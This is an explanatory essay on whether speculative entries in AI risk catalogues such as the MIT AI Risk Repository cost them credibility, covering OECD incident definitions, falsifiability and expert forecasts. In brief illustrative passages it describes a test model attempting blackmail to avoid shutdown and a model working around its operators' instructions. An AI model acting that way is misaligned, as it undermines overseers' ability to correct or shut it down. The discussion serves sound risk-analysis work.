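# Credibility costs of speculative entries in AI risk taxonomies

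## What counts as a speculative entry, and what credibility a catalogue can lose

An AI risk catalogue is a structured list of ways AI systems fail or cause harm, published as a taxonomy, register, repository or risk profile. Regulators consult these catalogues when deciding what a rule should cover. Companies use them as checklists in product reviews, auditors build test plans from them, and researchers search them for neglected problems.

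Many catalogues list failures that have already harmed people alongside failures that their compilers only expect. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match can appear a few lines from an AI system that pursues its own goals against its designers' wishes. Critics object that the expected failures undermine the recorded ones, because a regulator or engineer who meets an entry that looks far-fetched may stop trusting the whole list or stop reading it. An entry's credibility cost is how much less willing its presence makes readers to act on the catalogue's other entries. An implausible entry therefore has no credibility cost if readers dismiss it but still act on all the rest.

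Whether the objection holds depends on what "speculative" and "credibility" mean, and both words have several meanings that come apart in practice.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a useful example because it compiles other catalogues. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents whose main purpose was to classify AI risks, copied each risk as its authors had presented it, and put the results in a public database. The database held 777 risks from 43 documents in June 2024 and 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. These frameworks include academic papers, company reports and NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The literature is young, with 93% of the documents appearing after 2020, most of them as preprints or conference papers.

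Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies go through the Repository's subject headings in design reviews and that auditors draw test scenarios from its individual entries. The Repository appears to be widely used, though the evidence consists of the project's own figures and testimonials it selected. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, the project's website has had more than 370,000 users, and the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026 cite its work. Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, based its own framework of controls partly on the Repository.

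Each risk in the database has three causal codes. *Entity* records whether the risk results from a decision or action by an AI system (42% of risks), a human (38%) or something else. *Intent* records whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal (35%) or an unexpected one (35%). *Timing* records whether the risk arises before deployment (13%) or after it (62%), and the rest are unclear or span both stages. A separate scheme sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to the welfare of AI systems.

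The template that the compilers filled in for each risk had columns for the source's title, abstract, author, year and outlet, for the risk's name and description, and for a page number, but none for the strength of the evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page lists "supporting evidence" for each risk, which consists of quotes and page numbers. These prove only that an earlier author listed the risk, not that anyone has seen the failure happen. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, writing that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks".

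The timing code is easy to misread as a sign that a risk has occurred. "Post-deployment" means only that the risk would arise after a product is deployed, whether or not it ever has. Someone who filters for this code to find real events may find users leaking trade secrets to a chatbot's developer, as Samsung employees did by accident when they used OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with coding tasks, but they will also get failures that some author has only predicted.

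The gap follows from how the compilers built the list. A catalogue's admission rule is the stated test an entry must pass, and the Repository's rule is that a risk is included when a qualifying document classifies it. Slattery and colleagues also adopt the Society for Risk Analysis's notion of risk, under which the "possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" is enough to count as a risk. They developed their subject headings from a 2022 DeepMind taxonomy that separated observed from anticipated risks, but they did not give that distinction its own column.

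The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps its record of real events separate from the Repository. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker of 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms from deployed AI, and sorts them under the same taxonomy as the Repository. Its *AI Incident Tracker* includes severity scores and an assessment of information quality for each incident, fields of a kind the Repository lacks. The Initiative also asks AI assistants, in a guidance file, to "distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks".

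A careful reader can therefore go from the risks to the incidents. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a tool that shows the literature on a subdomain next to "what has actually happened" in it. But subdomains are broad. One covers cyberattacks, weapon development and mass harm, so a recorded case of AI-written malware would appear beside an entry on AI-designed pathogens and make it seem that those had happened too. Expert ratings are also by subdomain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged the likelihood and severity of harms in each of the 24 subdomains, but did not rate individual entries.

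At least one user of the Repository has mistaken its entries for incident reports. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* presents 147 incidents as a sample from "a far larger public record", and its compilers count the Repository's 1,700 entries in that record, alongside two real incident collections. None of the 1,700 is an incident report. A single web page is weak evidence about readers in general, but the mistake is easy to make with a list that has no column to prevent it.

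### Documented, demonstrated and speculative entries

A division into "real" and "hypothetical" is too crude for a list of this sort, mainly because it has no place for laboratory results. Three kinds of entry need separate names:

- A **documented entry** describes a failure that has occurred in real use and that a checkable source records.
- A **demonstrated entry** describes a failure that someone has produced in a test or experiment but that nobody has recorded in real use.
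- A **speculative entry** describes a failure that people expect on the strength of an argument or an analogy, and that nobody has documented or demonstrated. Another name for it is an anticipated failure.

These labels describe the evidence on record at a given date. They change when new evidence arrives, and they don't indicate how likely or severe a failure is. A speculative entry may describe a more probable failure than a documented entry about a freak event that will never recur.

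In argument, people often use "speculative" in another sense, and may mean only that the failure has not happened yet. Suppose there is no recorded case of a fault in one widely used model making several banks refuse sound loan applications in the same week. An entry for this failure would be speculative in that sense, even though the models exist, the banks use them, and it is clear how a shared fault would lead to simultaneous refusals.

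A different complaint is that the failure requires capabilities that do not exist yet. One example is an AI system that runs a whole national economy without human staff and that nobody can dislodge. An engineer has nothing to inspect for this failure in today's products. Such complaints also become outdated quickly, because each generation of models changes which capabilities count as missing.

Sometimes an entry is speculative because its mechanism is unproven. One of the Repository's subdomains describes personalised AI content that leaves people with no shared sense of reality. Such content and social division both exist, but no one has proven that the content causes the division.

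"Speculative" can also mean that nobody can estimate the probability. The Repository, for example, has entries on the mistreatment of AI systems that may be sentient. There is no agreed test for sentience, so there are no confirmed cases from which to calculate a rate. Experts will supply numbers if asked, as MIT's panel did for all 24 subdomains, including AI welfare. Sceptics and forecasters disagree about whether such numbers measure a probability or only summarise opinion.

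Meeting one of these complaints does not answer the others. A failure that happened once, for reasons nobody found, is documented even though its mechanism and frequency are unknown. A laboratory demonstration shows that the capability exists and often reveals the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use, if at all. A critic can therefore show that an entry has no calculable probability without showing that the failure is imaginary, and a defender who cites an experiment has not answered a complaint about probability. When used without qualification, "speculative" is safest if it means only that the failure has been neither documented nor demonstrated.

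### Incidents, hazards and three hard cases

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts and policymakers deliberated for over 18 months.

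An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four classes of harm qualify:

- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
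- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is defined like an AI incident, with the same list of harms, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with AI-related risks in general, insofar as they could lead to incidents.

Incidents roughly match documented entries, although the OECD definition requires harm and does not require a checkable source. The hazard category is too broad to separate out speculative entries. It includes both a failure that a laboratory has reproduced a hundred times and a failure that rests on an analogy, and Perset and Aranda set no threshold for "plausibly". They wrote the definitions to support a common framework for reporting incidents, which may need only a distinction between actual and potential harm, but that distinction does not grade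 the potential harms in a catalogue.

A failure that has appeared only in a contrived test shows the difference. Suppose researchers tell a model that a technician is about to switch it off, leave embarrassing emails about the technician within its reach, and remove every other way to avoid shutdown, and the model attempts blackmail. In the OECD's terms, this is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. In the three-way division, the category depends on how the entry is worded. "A model under threat of shutdown can attempt blackmail" is demonstrated, but "Office assistants will blackmail employees" is still speculative because the researchers removed alternatives that an office assistant would normally have. Compilers can move an entry from speculative to demonstrated without new evidence by wording it so loosely that the test seems to cover it. If a test instead damages an outsider's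 computers, the event is an incident under the OECD definition, which includes harm from development. Compilers can also reasonably treat the entry as documented, since the damage fell outside the experiment.

Existing sources classify near misses differently. Suppose a hospital's software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices in time. Perset and Aranda would call this a hazard. The AI Incident Database would include it, because its scope is "harms or near harms realized in the real world". In the three-way division, whether this case can document an entry depends on whether the entry names the failure or the harm. The wrong recommendation is a documented failure, because it happened in real use and somebody recorded it. No death is documented, so an entry entitled "deaths from AI dosing errors" could not rest on this case.

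Slow social harms are the hardest to classify. Suppose a country's citizens agree on fewer and fewer facts as personalised AI content spreads, and researchers dispute whether the content is to blame. The OECD definition could cover this process because it includes a "series of events", indirect effects and harm to communities. Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that harm can last for a long time. But the AI system still has to lead to the harm, so a dispute about the cause is also a dispute about whether there was an incident. Under the three-way division, the entry is speculative until a checkable source establishes the link. This is uncomfortable because the harm may already be affecting millions of people. The standard favours sudden events with identifiable victims, and a compiler who treats documentation as a measure of importance will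 carry that bias into the catalogue.

Classifying recorded events also takes judgment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies that classify them.

### Credibility as what readers do

What readers do with a catalogue is a better measure of its credibility than whether they say they trust it, and this measure differs by audience. A catalogue has credibility with regulators when they adopt its categories in rules and guidance, or at least cite it. It has credibility with engineers when they act on it by checking whether an entry applies to their system and, where it does, changing the design or adding a test. Critics treat it as credible when they argue with its contents, for example by explaining at length why a proposed mechanism would not work, instead of dismissing the whole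 list as hype.

One of these behaviours can change without the others. A regulator who worries about gaps in a rule may cite a catalogue for the same breadth that makes an engineer stop using it. A claim that a catalogue has "lost credibility" is therefore incomplete without a specified audience.

The Repository's citations and users indicate how much credibility it has, but they do not measure credibility cost, which is the difference in credibility between the catalogue as it stands and the same catalogue without a given entry. They are evidence against the most sweeping version of the objection, because companies and an international report use the Repository even though it mixes speculative and documented entries throughout and has no evidence field. A list that separated the two might still have done better. To find out, researchers could give one group of readers the full catalogue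 and a similar group the catalogue without its speculative entries, then compare what each group did about the documented ones. Few such experiments have been done on AI risk catalogues, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

### A constructed example

A small model shows how the cost could arise. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose an engineer has one AI system to protect and a catalogue of 100 entries, of which 40 are documented and 60 are speculative. Half of the documented entries apply to the engineer's system, as do 2% of the speculative ones. Checking an entry takes an amount *c* of time or money, and finding one that applies is worth 4*c*. If a share *p* of the entries applies, each check returns 4*pc* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 25%.

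| What the engineer reads | Entries | Entries that apply | Share | Cost | Value | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list, mixed | 100 | 21.2 | 21.2% | 100*c* | 84.8*c* | −15.2*c* |
| Documented part | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40*c* | 80*c* | +40*c* |
| Speculative part | 60 | 1.2 | 2% | 60*c* | 4.8*c* | −55.2*c* |

The mixed list yields 21.2%, which is below the threshold, so the engineer drops it. Twenty documented entries that apply to the system go unread, and the engineer forgoes a net gain of 40*c*. This fully meets the definition of a credibility cost, even though the engineer may believe every word in the catalogue. Too low a share of useful entries can cause the loss on its own.

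The harm from speculative entries builds up unevenly. With 40 documented entries and *n* speculative ones, the share that applies is (20 + 0.02*n*) / (40 + *n*), which stays above 25% up to *n* = 43. The first 43 speculative entries make the list more tedious but don't change what the engineer does. With the 44th, the share falls below 25% and the engineer stops using the list, which a compiler who judges each addition on its own merits would not foresee.

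Once the list is sorted, the documented entries are worth checking, at a hit rate of 50%. The speculative entries, at 2%, are worth checking only if a hit is worth more than 50*c*. That is a high bar, but averting a single catastrophe could be worth far more than fifty checks. The mixed list is worth reading as a whole once a speculative hit is worth more than about 17*c*, because the value of the documented entries offsets some of the effort spent on the speculative ones. The drawback of sorting is that if a speculative hit is worth between 17*c* and 50*c*, the engineer would skip speculative entries that they would have read in a mixed list. Compilers who care most about the speculative entries therefore have a reason to keep the list mixed, provided their readers agree that a hit is worth that much.

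This argument depends above all on the assumption that the engineer cannot tell the entries apart. Suppose instead that the engineer can recognise an entry's kind at a glance, with effort *s* per entry. Sorting all 100 entries and checking only the documented ones then gives a net gain of 40*c* − 100*s*, which is positive whenever a glance takes less than two fifths of the effort of a full check. The credibility cost shrinks to the effort of sorting. A glance would be enough for some entries, since most engineers can easily see that AI welfare is not on their incident log. For others, the engineer would have to look up the original paper, and in a database without an evidence field that may take nearly as much effort as the check itself.

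Other assumptions matter less but could still affect the result. The engineer knows the average yield in advance and reads everything or nothing, whereas real readers sample a page or two and then skip around. Every check is assumed to take the same effort, but a speculative failure may be harder to check for because there may be no test to run. The engineer also rejects the mixed list by a narrow margin. If 24 of the 40 documented entries applied instead of 20, the list would yield 25.2% and the engineer would keep it.

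The model also leaves out distrust, which is what most people mean by a loss of credibility. A reader may take a far-fetched entry as a sign that the compilers are careless or have an agenda, and may lower their estimate of the documented entries too. In the example, that estimate would have to fall from 50% to below 25% before the engineer gave up on the sorted list as well. Sorting doesn't prevent this loss of trust, because the far-fetched entries still appear under the same compilers' names.

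## Whether speculative entries make a catalogue unfalsifiable

One source of such distrust is the charge that speculative entries make a catalogue unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing anyone could observe would count against it. The argument has four steps:

1. A speculative entry claims only that a failure could happen.
2. No period without the failure contradicts "could".
3. Compilers therefore add entries and never have a reason to remove one.
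4. So nothing that happens can prove the catalogue wrong.

If the argument is sound, readers learn little from finding a failure on the list, because it would stay there whatever happened.

### Two versions of the objection

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the position of people who warn that AI may kill everyone unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the only reply he usually got was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He was attacking campaigners for restrictions on AI, but his questions apply equally well to a catalogue entry that comes with no test.

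Andreessen also argues that the fear is a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, and code has no goals. This second argument weakens the first because it commits him to a view about what AI systems can do, and experiments can count against that view. If a model in a test works around its operators' instructions to finish a task, that is evidence against the claim that software cannot act against its owners' wishes, whatever one thinks about extinction.

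Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, but they argue that forecasters have no good way to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no comparable past cases of human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. No such theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%,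 even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Answering one of the two objections exposes an entry to the other. An entry without a probability avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, but a decade without the harm it describes would not contradict it. Adding a probability makes the entry testable in principle, but readers can then ask where the number came from.

Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that the evidence is thin but dispute what follows from that. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are still useful, including for policy. A commenter on the original essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Lohn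 (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts from the same shortage of empirical evidence but recommends that analysts express their uncertainty with tools other than probability.

### What a quiet period can rule out

A single case proves that a failure could happen, but no number of years without one disproves it. This is true of documented entries as well as speculative ones. Once a chatbot has leaked a trade secret, "chatbots could leak trade secrets" remains true even if engineers fix the cause and it never happens again. The advantage of a documented entry is that it also includes a claim about a particular event, which a reader can check.

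When an entry implies a failure rate, a period without failures is evidence about whether the entry is right. If a failure has the same chance *p* of occurring in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a rate above about 1% is hard to believe.

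Calendar time is a much weaker test, because years are few. Three years without an occurrence, treated as three trials, only rule out yearly rates above 63%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut 3/*n* is inaccurate for such a small *n*.) It would take about 300 such years to lower the bound to 1% a year. Trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand runs of one test on one model reveal much more about that test than about AI systems in general.

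The same three years provide more information when used to compare rival hypotheses. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that a failure has a 30% chance of happening each year, and 50% to a rival hypothesis that it never happens. The chance of three years without the failure is 0.7³, or 34.3%, under the first hypothesis and 100% under the rival. After three such years, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to 0.343 / (0.343 + 1), or about 26%. The table gives the results for longer and shorter periods, and for a hypothesis with a yearly chance of only 1%.

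| Quiet years | Belief in a 30% yearly chance | Belief in a 1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 33% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 49.2% |
| 9 | 4% | 47.7% |

Nine years without an incident nearly rule out a frequent failure but barely count against a rare one. The unfalsifiability objection is therefore weak against entries about everyday malfunctions but strong against entries about rare catastrophes, the kind Andreessen had in mind.

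Both calculations assume that the failure was possible throughout the period. Many speculative entries concern systems that don't exist yet, so nobody should expect those failures now. The blogger titotal makes this point about deaths in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, arguing that a trend line through the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current technology and not the future technology that worries people. This is a fair reply to someone who finds the years without failures reassuring, but a defender can repeat it forever unless the entry names in advance the capability that must exist before an absence of failures counts as evidence against it.

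### Refuting an entry, a mechanism or a catalogue

Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because one side is discussing the predicted event and the other the mechanism behind it. Take the earlier example of a fault in a shared AI model that makes several banks refuse sound loan applications in the same week. To refute the entry, a critic would have to show that such a week will not happen, or that it is much rarer than the entry implies. The mechanism is easier to refute, because researchers could plant a fault in the shared model and find that each bank's own adjustments cancel it out. The entry might still be correct, because the banks may also buy their data from one supplier, and an error there could have the same effect. But the compilers would need to supply a new justification for it.

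Much of the disagreement also concerns mechanisms. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and classify the premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts and rarely over current facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast it would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Speakers left about a third of the causal premises unstated, compared with about 5% of the forecasts. This pattern comes from podcast interviews, but it suggests a problem for anyone who builds a catalogue from other people's writing. If an author predicts a failure without explaining how it would happen, the copied entry will lack the part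 that is easiest to test.

A catalogue can be wrong in ways that have little to do with any single prediction. The MIT AI Risk Repository is built on the claim that certain documents list certain risks, and a reader can refute that claim for any entry if the passage isn't on the cited page. The fourth step of the argument is therefore false as it stands. The argument's defenders can fairly answer that people consult a catalogue to learn what might go wrong, not what other authors have written.

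A catalogue that claims to be comprehensive can also be wrong by omission, when a failure occurs that none of its entries covers. This gives compilers an incentive to add entries, because a compiler who leaves out a failure that later makes the news looks careless, while few people notice an entry for a failure that never happens. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar incentive in forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates the probability of a rare event loses almost nothing, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of the range.

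The third step, that compilers add entries and never remove them, thus plausibly describes their incentives, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "could". The Repository's rapid growth is consistent with this step but doesn't prove it, because a total doesn't show how many entries were removed. Its admission rule does make removal hard to justify, because a document that listed a risk in 2023 will still list it ten years later, even if the risk hasn't materialized.

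### Garfinkel's selection argument

Even if compilers removed every entry that research had cleared up, their list would still look suspicious. Garfinkel (2022) gives the reason in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. He observed that people who study existential risks worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse, and argued that we should expect this even if they are perfectly rational.

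Suppose someone hears about several possible threats to human survival and gives each a 10% chance of being a major risk. If research can settle whether a threat is a major risk, there is a 90% chance that it will find it is not. Worry therefore tends to fall for the threats that can be analysed and stay the same for the others. Climate researchers have tested models, temperature records and well-defined concepts such as sea level. People who study misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend) must rely on analogies, ambiguous concepts and observations of present-day systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

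Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 90% chance of being a dud that never pays and a 10% chance of paying every time, and the player cannot see the payouts. One machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it is a dud. The other has no markings, so its chance of paying stays at 10%. If the first machine turns out to be a dud, the player is right to prefer the unmarked one, although nothing about it has changed.

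The same process would raise the share of uncheckable entries in a catalogue. If a catalogue has 100 speculative entries, each with a 10% chance of describing a real danger, and researchers can investigate 80 of them, they will on average clear 72 and confirm 8. If the compilers delete the 72, 28 entries remain, 20 of which nobody can investigate. The uncheckable share has risen from 20% to 71% without any bias in the compiling. A critic who sees only the final list could easily conclude that the compilers favour uncheckable claims.

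Garfinkel's argument does not fully support either side. An entry's survival is not evidence that the danger is real, because the 20 uncheckable entries are no more likely to be true than they were at the start. But keeping them isn't irrational, because on average two of them describe real dangers and nobody knows which.

The strength of this defence depends on the starting figure of 10%, which commenters on Garfinkel's post disputed. One said that about 99% of the ideas that prompt the thought "maybe that could be a huge threat" later look implausible. If those end up at 1% and the rest at 100%, the starting figure should be no more than 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or roughly 2%. Another thought that a technology more powerful than humans might justify starting from 50%. Elsewhere in the discussion, Garfinkel explained that he meant 10% only for the most plausible candidates, and that it is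 reasonable to start below 1% for an idea such as extinction through the collapse of honeybee populations. A catalogue with hundreds of speculative entries must contain many that are about as implausible as the honeybee example, so his defence covers only some of them.

### How to make an entry testable

Compilers can avoid much of the objection through the way they write entries. A testable entry names a capability, a setting and a date, and comes with a retirement rule, which is the stated condition for removing or downgrading it. "Reliance on similar AI models could cause correlated failures in finance" has none of these. Here is one way to rewrite it, with invented thresholds:

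| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Capability | Credit models built on one shared base model refuse sound applications because of the same fault. |
| Setting | Consumer lending by the ten largest banks in a named country. |
| Confirming event | At least three of the banks each refuse 1,000 or more sound applications in the same week, and the regulator traces the refusals to the shared model. |
| Date | 31 December 2030. |
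| Retirement rule | Downgrade the entry if no such week occurs by the date, provided that at least three of the banks used the shared model for two years. Remove it if tests with planted faults also show that the banks' refusals do not coincide. |

The proviso about two years of use deals with the "not yet" reply. If the deadline passes and the banks have not adopted a shared model, the compilers should record the entry as untested rather than refuted. The rule should also forbid them to extend the deadline without new evidence, because otherwise they could postpone it forever.

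The rewritten entry is so precise that it would not count two banks each refusing 5,000 sound applications, although most readers would feel that the warning had come true. A more serious problem is that the absence of a rare disaster is a poor reason to retire an entry about it. If an entry correctly gives a catastrophe a 10% chance of occurring within five years, a rule that retires entries when nothing happens in that time has a 90% chance of deleting a correct warning. For such entries, the retirement rule has to depend on something researchers can test sooner, such as whether models have the necessary capability or whether an intermediate step in the mechanism works.

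Asking authors to commit themselves in this way has a precedent in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The proposal was informed by consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. Developers should also give falsification conditions for their overall conclusions, state whether they registered those conditions in advance, and include predictions about performance in the near future. Registration matters because developers who set the conditions after seeing the results can choose them to support any conclusion.

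STREAM applies only partly to catalogues. A developer's report covers a particular model that testers can examine before release, but a catalogue entry usually concerns AI systems in general, including future ones. McCaslin and colleagues also aimed to improve only how tests are reported, so a developer could follow the standard perfectly and still rely on a bad test. Still, compilers could use the question about ruling a capability in or out with little change. If they couldn't answer it for an entry, that entry would be a good candidate for rewriting.

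*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles that shift the burden of testing to people who claim a system is safe. Following Karl Popper, Navaie treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe attempts to refute it. One counterexample would refute "this system will not help anyone build a weapon", whereas "this system could help someone build a weapon" can't be refuted in this way. Defenders can therefore answer Andreessen that people who deny a risk are also making a claim, and one that is easier to test.

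Navaie holds that researchers may not dismiss even a seemingly negligible risk without justification. He wrote this for research on AI safety, where the aim is to prevent irreversible harm. But if compilers applied the same standard to a catalogue, each entry would stay until somebody justified removing it, and the list would grow just as critics complain. A retirement rule shares the burden of justification more evenly, because compilers state in advance what would justify removing an entry.

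The evidence for Navaie's code is preliminary. In a pilot, he alone coded ten papers on AI alignment and found that nine discussed their limitations and none cited independent verification of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such verification runs from zero to 27.8%. Navaie also reports good agreement in an audit that scored eight papers against the code (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but not that it makes research more reliable.

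### Testing many entries together

A set of entries can be testable even when no single entry is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two predict separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

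The numbers are this large because the forecasters are equally good on 99% of questions, and chance variation on those questions hides the difference on the rest. Testing only the small probabilities takes far fewer questions. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, as a forecaster claims, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happens, there is good reason to suspect exaggeration. This method cannot test forecasts of extinction directly, because there is no set of 300 independent cases to check, and skill on other questions may not transfer. But a catalogue with hundreds of dated entries and stated probabilities could be checked this way.

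*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT survey of 272 experts, comes closest to such a forecast. It ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risk domains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are.

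Taken at face value, this is a falsifiable prediction. The expected number of domains with a catastrophe is the sum of their probabilities, even if the catastrophes are linked, so the 18 domains alone contribute at least 1.8. The panel also gave each of the other six domains more than 5%, which raises the total above 2.1.

If a count in 2030 found no catastrophe in any domain, that would be evidence against the panel's estimates, but its strength would depend on how the domains are linked. If the 18 domains were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in any of them would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If catastrophes tended to occur together, that chance could be as high as 78.5%, since the panel gave the most dangerous domain a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated, and they warn against reading the results as a high probability of at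 least one catastrophe, which they did not ask the panel to estimate. The domains also overlap, so one disaster could count in two of them. For example, if AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

The definition of "catastrophic" makes the forecast harder to check. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. A million deaths would be hard to miss, but a $100 billion loss could depend on whether a fall in share prices counts or whether small frauds add up over five years. People could also argue indefinitely about whether AI had caused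 a democratic collapse. Anyone who wants to score the panel in 2030 should settle these questions now, before it is clear whom the answers would favour.

Each percentage is also an average of the probabilities given by experts who rated only risks within their own expertise, so it can reach 10% even if most of them gave a much lower figure. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, for example, the mean is 10.8% and the median is 2%. The count of "18 of 24" also depends on the 10% threshold. The panel's average for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample of experts might have put that domain below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative nevertheless states on its website that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over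 five years as "intolerable", which is the sort of policy use that Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

If no catastrophe has occurred by 2030, modest safeguards would not be enough to explain the result. The forecast assumes business as usual, so a defender could still say that companies and governments had acted on the warnings. But the panel also gave estimates for a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards. In that scenario, five domains stayed above 10% and the other 19 at 5% or more, for an expected count of at least 1.45.

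## The AI ethics critique and the charge of advocacy

AI ethics researchers study how AI harms people through discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, among other things. They object to speculative entries less because they are hard to test than because they compete with recorded harms for attention. They can therefore object even to an entry that specifies a capability, a setting and a date. Critics often treat four claims as one, although each needs its own evidence and has its own consequence for a catalogue.

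| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Consequence for an entry if true |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative harms distract from present ones (the distraction claim) | Concern, money or legislative time for present harms falls when speculative harms get more | The entry may be correct, but listing it has a cost |
| The concern rests on an ideology | People who reject the ideology have no reason to share the concern | Its importance depends on values that many readers do not hold |
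| The concern serves AI companies | Companies promote it for gain, or escape rules because of it | Readers should look for what the list leaves out |
| The concern rests on unexamined assumptions about technology | The argument needs a premise that nobody has defended | The reason for expecting the failure is weaker |

Only the fourth claim is a reason to doubt that the failure will happen. The other claims can all be true of an entry that later proves correct.

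### Distraction and ideology

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published a letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. DAIR (2023), a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, answered with a statement by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

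Gebru and her co-authors supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought it steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from harms already under way. They pointed to companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media reproducing oppression and damaging the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and called it a "dangerous ideology". They also objected to describing software as a mind, because this shifts responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. They attributed the race to build larger models to the profit motive.

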